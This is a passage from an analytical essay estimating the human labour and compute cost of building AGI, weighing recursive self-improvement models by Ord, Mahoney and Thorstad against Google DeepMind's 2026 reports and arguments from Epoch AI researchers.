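OpenAI had about 3,000 employees in mid-2025 and Google DeepMind about 6,000. Both have grown since, but all the leading laboratories in the United States and China together probably employ only tens of thousands of people.

OpenAI's British company had an average of 110 staff in 2025, who cost an average of £2.3 million each, mostly in salaries and share awards (Ingham, 2026, *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*). OpenAI as a whole spent $34 billion that year (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*). At the British average of about $3 million per person, that would pay for about 11,000 people, with nothing left for computers.

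More people work as experts supplying training data, but they work much less. At $30 an hour, Mercor's payments to its experts in the first half of 2026 would buy about 14 million hours of work, equivalent to 14,000 people working full time for those six months.

The chip industry is far larger. It directly employed more than two million people worldwide in 2021, according to the consultancy Deloitte, though most of them make chips for phones, cars and other products. The companies that matter most to AI employ far fewer. TSMC, which manufactures most advanced AI chips, had about 84,000 employees at the end of 2024. ASML, which makes the machines that print the finest circuits, had about 44,000, and the chip designer Nvidia had about 36,000.

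If AGI took the full-time work of five million people for twenty years, which is a generous assumption, the total would be 100 million years of work. At $100,000 a year, that would cost $10 trillion. The five million could include everyone in the chip industry and three million others who build data centres and power stations, prepare data and do research. In the reconstruction of Mahoney's estimate, 7.2 billion people dictate for almost fourteen years each, which is about 100 billion years of work, or a thousand times as much.

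### When AI does the research

AI agents might also do some of this work. Li and Bye estimate that the world's new chips could run enough agents to match the hours of at least 140 million full-time employees.

A large number of agents is not automatically a society, though. *Superminds Test* (2026) defines collective intelligence as a group doing better than its best member could alone. By that definition, a million agents that never read one another's work are no better than a million agents working separately. Copies of one model may also make the same mistakes and miss the same ideas. Human organizations benefit from people with different specialities, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) calls it an open question whether near-identical language models can benefit in the same way.

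If agents can do useful research on AI, they can make the next generation of agents better at it. The statistician I. J. Good described this possibility in 1965, and researchers now call it recursive self-improvement. Each improvement takes less work than the last only if the gain from one step more than offsets the extra difficulty of the next.

Suppose that each step doubles the efficiency of AI, and that the first costs $100 billion in research. If people do all the research, harder steps cost more. If AI does it, each step also halves the price of the research after it. If each step takes 1.5 times as much work as the last, the second costs $75 billion (100 × 1.5 ÷ 2) and the third about $56 billion. If each takes three times as much work as the last, the second costs $150 billion and the third $225 billion.

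| Work needed for each step, compared with the last | Cost of ten steps if people do the research | Cost of ten steps if AI does it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | $11 trillion | $380 billion |
| 2 times | $102 trillion | $1 trillion |
| 3 times | $3 quadrillion | $11 trillion |

In the last row, AI improves too slowly to offset the growing difficulty, so each step costs more than the one before, but AI still reduces the total by more than 99%. Self-improvement could therefore make AGI much cheaper without runaway growth. The example assumes that AI can do all the research from the beginning and leaves out the computation that experiments need.

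Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, sets out the usual mathematics in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Let *A* be the efficiency of AI and *L* the amount of research labour. In a standard model from economics,

*rate of progress = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)*

Here δ is a constant, and λ measures how much extra researchers help. It is at most 1, because researchers duplicate one another's work. The number β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If AI does the research on a fixed stock of chips, *L* grows in proportion to *A*, and the equation becomes

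*rate of progress ∝ A^(1+λ−β)*

Growth speeds up if λ is greater than β. If λ is less than β, progress continues but its percentage growth slows.

### Mahoney's argument about closed systems

Mahoney argues that self-improvement is not a shortcut, at least for an AI with no access to the outside world, because it adds very little information. Suppose a program repeatedly rewrites itself by fixed rules and receives no input. Anyone who has the first version can reproduce the millionth by running it and stopping at the right moment. The only extra information they need is the number one million, which takes about 20 bits to write, so the program has gained at most about 20 bits of information.

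The mathematics is sound, but a program can become much more capable without gaining information in this sense. AlphaGo Zero started with the rules of Go and a learning method, which together have a short description. It became far stronger than any person by using a lot of computation to work out the consequences of what it already had. A sealed-off AI could do the same in mathematics and much of programming, but it could not discover which drugs cause liver damage or which customers pay late. The argument therefore mainly shows why self-improvement would still need experiments and data.

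### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad has argued more broadly against what he calls the singularity hypothesis. This is the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, gives five reasons to doubt it:

1. Very rapid growth sustained over many orders of magnitude is an extraordinary claim, and it needs correspondingly strong evidence.
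2. Good ideas become harder to find. A billion dollars of research produced over forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one in the 2000s.
3. One slow component can hold back the rest. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the last tenth does not change, the whole process is only ten times faster.
4. Growth runs into physical limits, such as the size of atoms and the heat that circuits produce.
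5. Intelligence grows more slowly than computing power. The best chips had 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, but few people would say computers had become 33 million times more intelligent.

Thorstad's best evidence for the second objection comes from chips. Between 1971 and 2014 the industry doubled the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, while research productivity fell 18-fold. That drop was spread over about 21 doublings, so each doubling needed only about 14% more research than the last. If AI research became harder at the same rate, and AI did all of it, a doubling in efficiency would easily outweigh the extra difficulty. Nobody knows whether AI research will follow the same pattern, and the calculation does not account for the third objection.

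That objection is harder to answer, because even AI that wrote code instantly would have to wait for experiments to run and factories to produce chips. In its reply to Chollet, MIRI accepted that these delays would cancel much of any speed-up. It guessed that making AI researchers think 1,000 times faster might speed up progress only 50-fold.

Thorstad argues against the claim that machines will surpass people as far as people surpass mice. He accepts that diminishing returns may not be a severe obstacle to research that goes only "a hop, skip or jump beyond current knowledge". AGI only needs to match people, which requires much less progress, so self-improvement could lower its cost even if Thorstad is right about progress beyond that point.

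### How fast the loop can run

Ord also objects that the equations treat improvement as continuous, whereas an AI has to finish building its successor before the successor can start work. He calls the time this takes the generation time. If it never falls below some minimum, only a finite number of generations fit into any finite period, so capability cannot become infinite in that period, however much each generation adds.

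He illustrates the alternative with an example from the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff. Suppose AI takes over the work of making computers faster, and the first doubling in speed takes two years. The AI then works twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. An infinite number of doublings would fit into four years.

Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to fall towards zero like this. Redesigning the software around a model can take seconds, but training a better model takes months, and replacing the machines that print chips takes decades. He thinks AI progress could plausibly speed up as machines took over the research, settle at a fast but steady percentage rate, and eventually level off. A tenfold speed-up would still fit a decade of progress into each year.

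A minimum generation time would delay AGI more than it would raise the cost, since waiting for a training run to finish does not by itself require more chips or staff. The price could depend more on Ord's point that most of the models describe AI becoming more efficient, rather than becoming able to do new things. Ord says that in fields where no program can judge the results, even unlimited computation might not be enough with current designs and training environments. Self-improvement could then make existing abilities extremely cheap without producing some of the abilities AGI needs.

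### What Google DeepMind has reported

By late 2026 AI was doing a growing share of the work at leading laboratories, but its effect on the pace of progress was unclear. In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company credited to more computation and organizational investment.

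Thorstad's point about slow components helps explain this finding. If the other 12% of changes took no time and the 88% took as long as before, the work would go only about 14% faster (1 ÷ 0.88). The real effect could be larger, because AI probably also saves time on changes that people steer, or smaller, because writing code is only one part of research.

In an interview published on November 29, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains. The News International reported this in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*. He may have had newer evidence, but he also has an interest in making his company's progress sound impressive.

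The two statements can both be true. If ideas are getting harder to find, a laboratory may need more and more help from AI to keep improving at the same rate. AI would then be a major cause of the gains without causing any acceleration. Its help would still reduce the cost of AGI, because the laboratory would otherwise have to hire more people or accept slower progress.

Ord warns that measurements over a short period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion. The October finding is good evidence that AI had not yet transformed research at one leading laboratory, but it provides little evidence about what will happen if the share of changes that need a person falls to 20%.

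### Progress that depends on the whole economy

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu doubt that automating research would be enough. They worked on forecasting at Epoch AI before founding Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate all work. In Patel's *AGI is still 30 years away*, a 2025 podcast interview, Besiroglu says that talk of an intelligence explosion is like calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion". Engines mattered, but so did changes in farming, transport, law, finance and where people lived. He expects cleverer AI to be one of many changes that speed up growth.

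Erdil makes a related argument in an Epoch AI podcast with his colleague Matthew Barnett. He says automating mathematics would not suddenly produce many new inventions, because mathematics is only one input to technological progress, which has perhaps hundreds of bottlenecks. Barnett expects most of AI's value to come from ordinary work across the economy, such as manufacturing, maintenance and organizing other workers.

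This argument is strong for full automation, which would need robots, power stations and new ways of working in almost every industry. It is weaker for the first AGI, because a developer can buy chips and electricity without reorganizing farming or law.

Erdil has also underestimated how quickly businesses would pay for AI. In 2023 he thought leading laboratories might need ten years to reach annual revenues of $30 billion or $100 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic together reached $105 billion in less than three years. Erdil considers revenue a better measure of progress than scores in mathematics, and by the time of the podcast he had shortened his forecasts because of it.

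Besiroglu's reasons for expecting AGI to take decades bear directly on its cost. He says that AI has gained a major new ability, such as playing complex games, using language or reasoning, about once every three years, or once for every thousandfold increase in training computation. It might still need several more, such as staying coherent over long projects and acting independently. He thought there was room for only three or four more tenfold increases in training computation before AI took up a sizable share of world output.

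At today's price of about $105 million for 10²⁶ FLOP, a training run 1,000 times larger than the largest known one would cost about $525 billion. If AGI needed two new abilities, each requiring a thousandfold increase in computation, the run would cost $525 trillion. If it needed three, the run would cost $525 quadrillion. This is one of the few arguments that can give a cost on Mahoney's scale for a single system. It assumes that each new ability will keep needing a thousand times more computation, and that neither cheaper chips nor better methods will reduce the cost.

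Progress since the interview suggests that the resources needed for a new ability are not fixed. Erdil complained in 2025 that AI agents couldn't even book a flight properly. By December 2026 the best models could often finish day-long software projects, although the largest training runs had probably grown only about tenfold. Besiroglu had said he would change his mind substantially if AI could finish an unfamiliar new video game, ideally one with no earlier version that people had discussed online. GPT-6 Astra's wins at the sequel to Slay the Spire come close to this, except that people had discussed the original game online.
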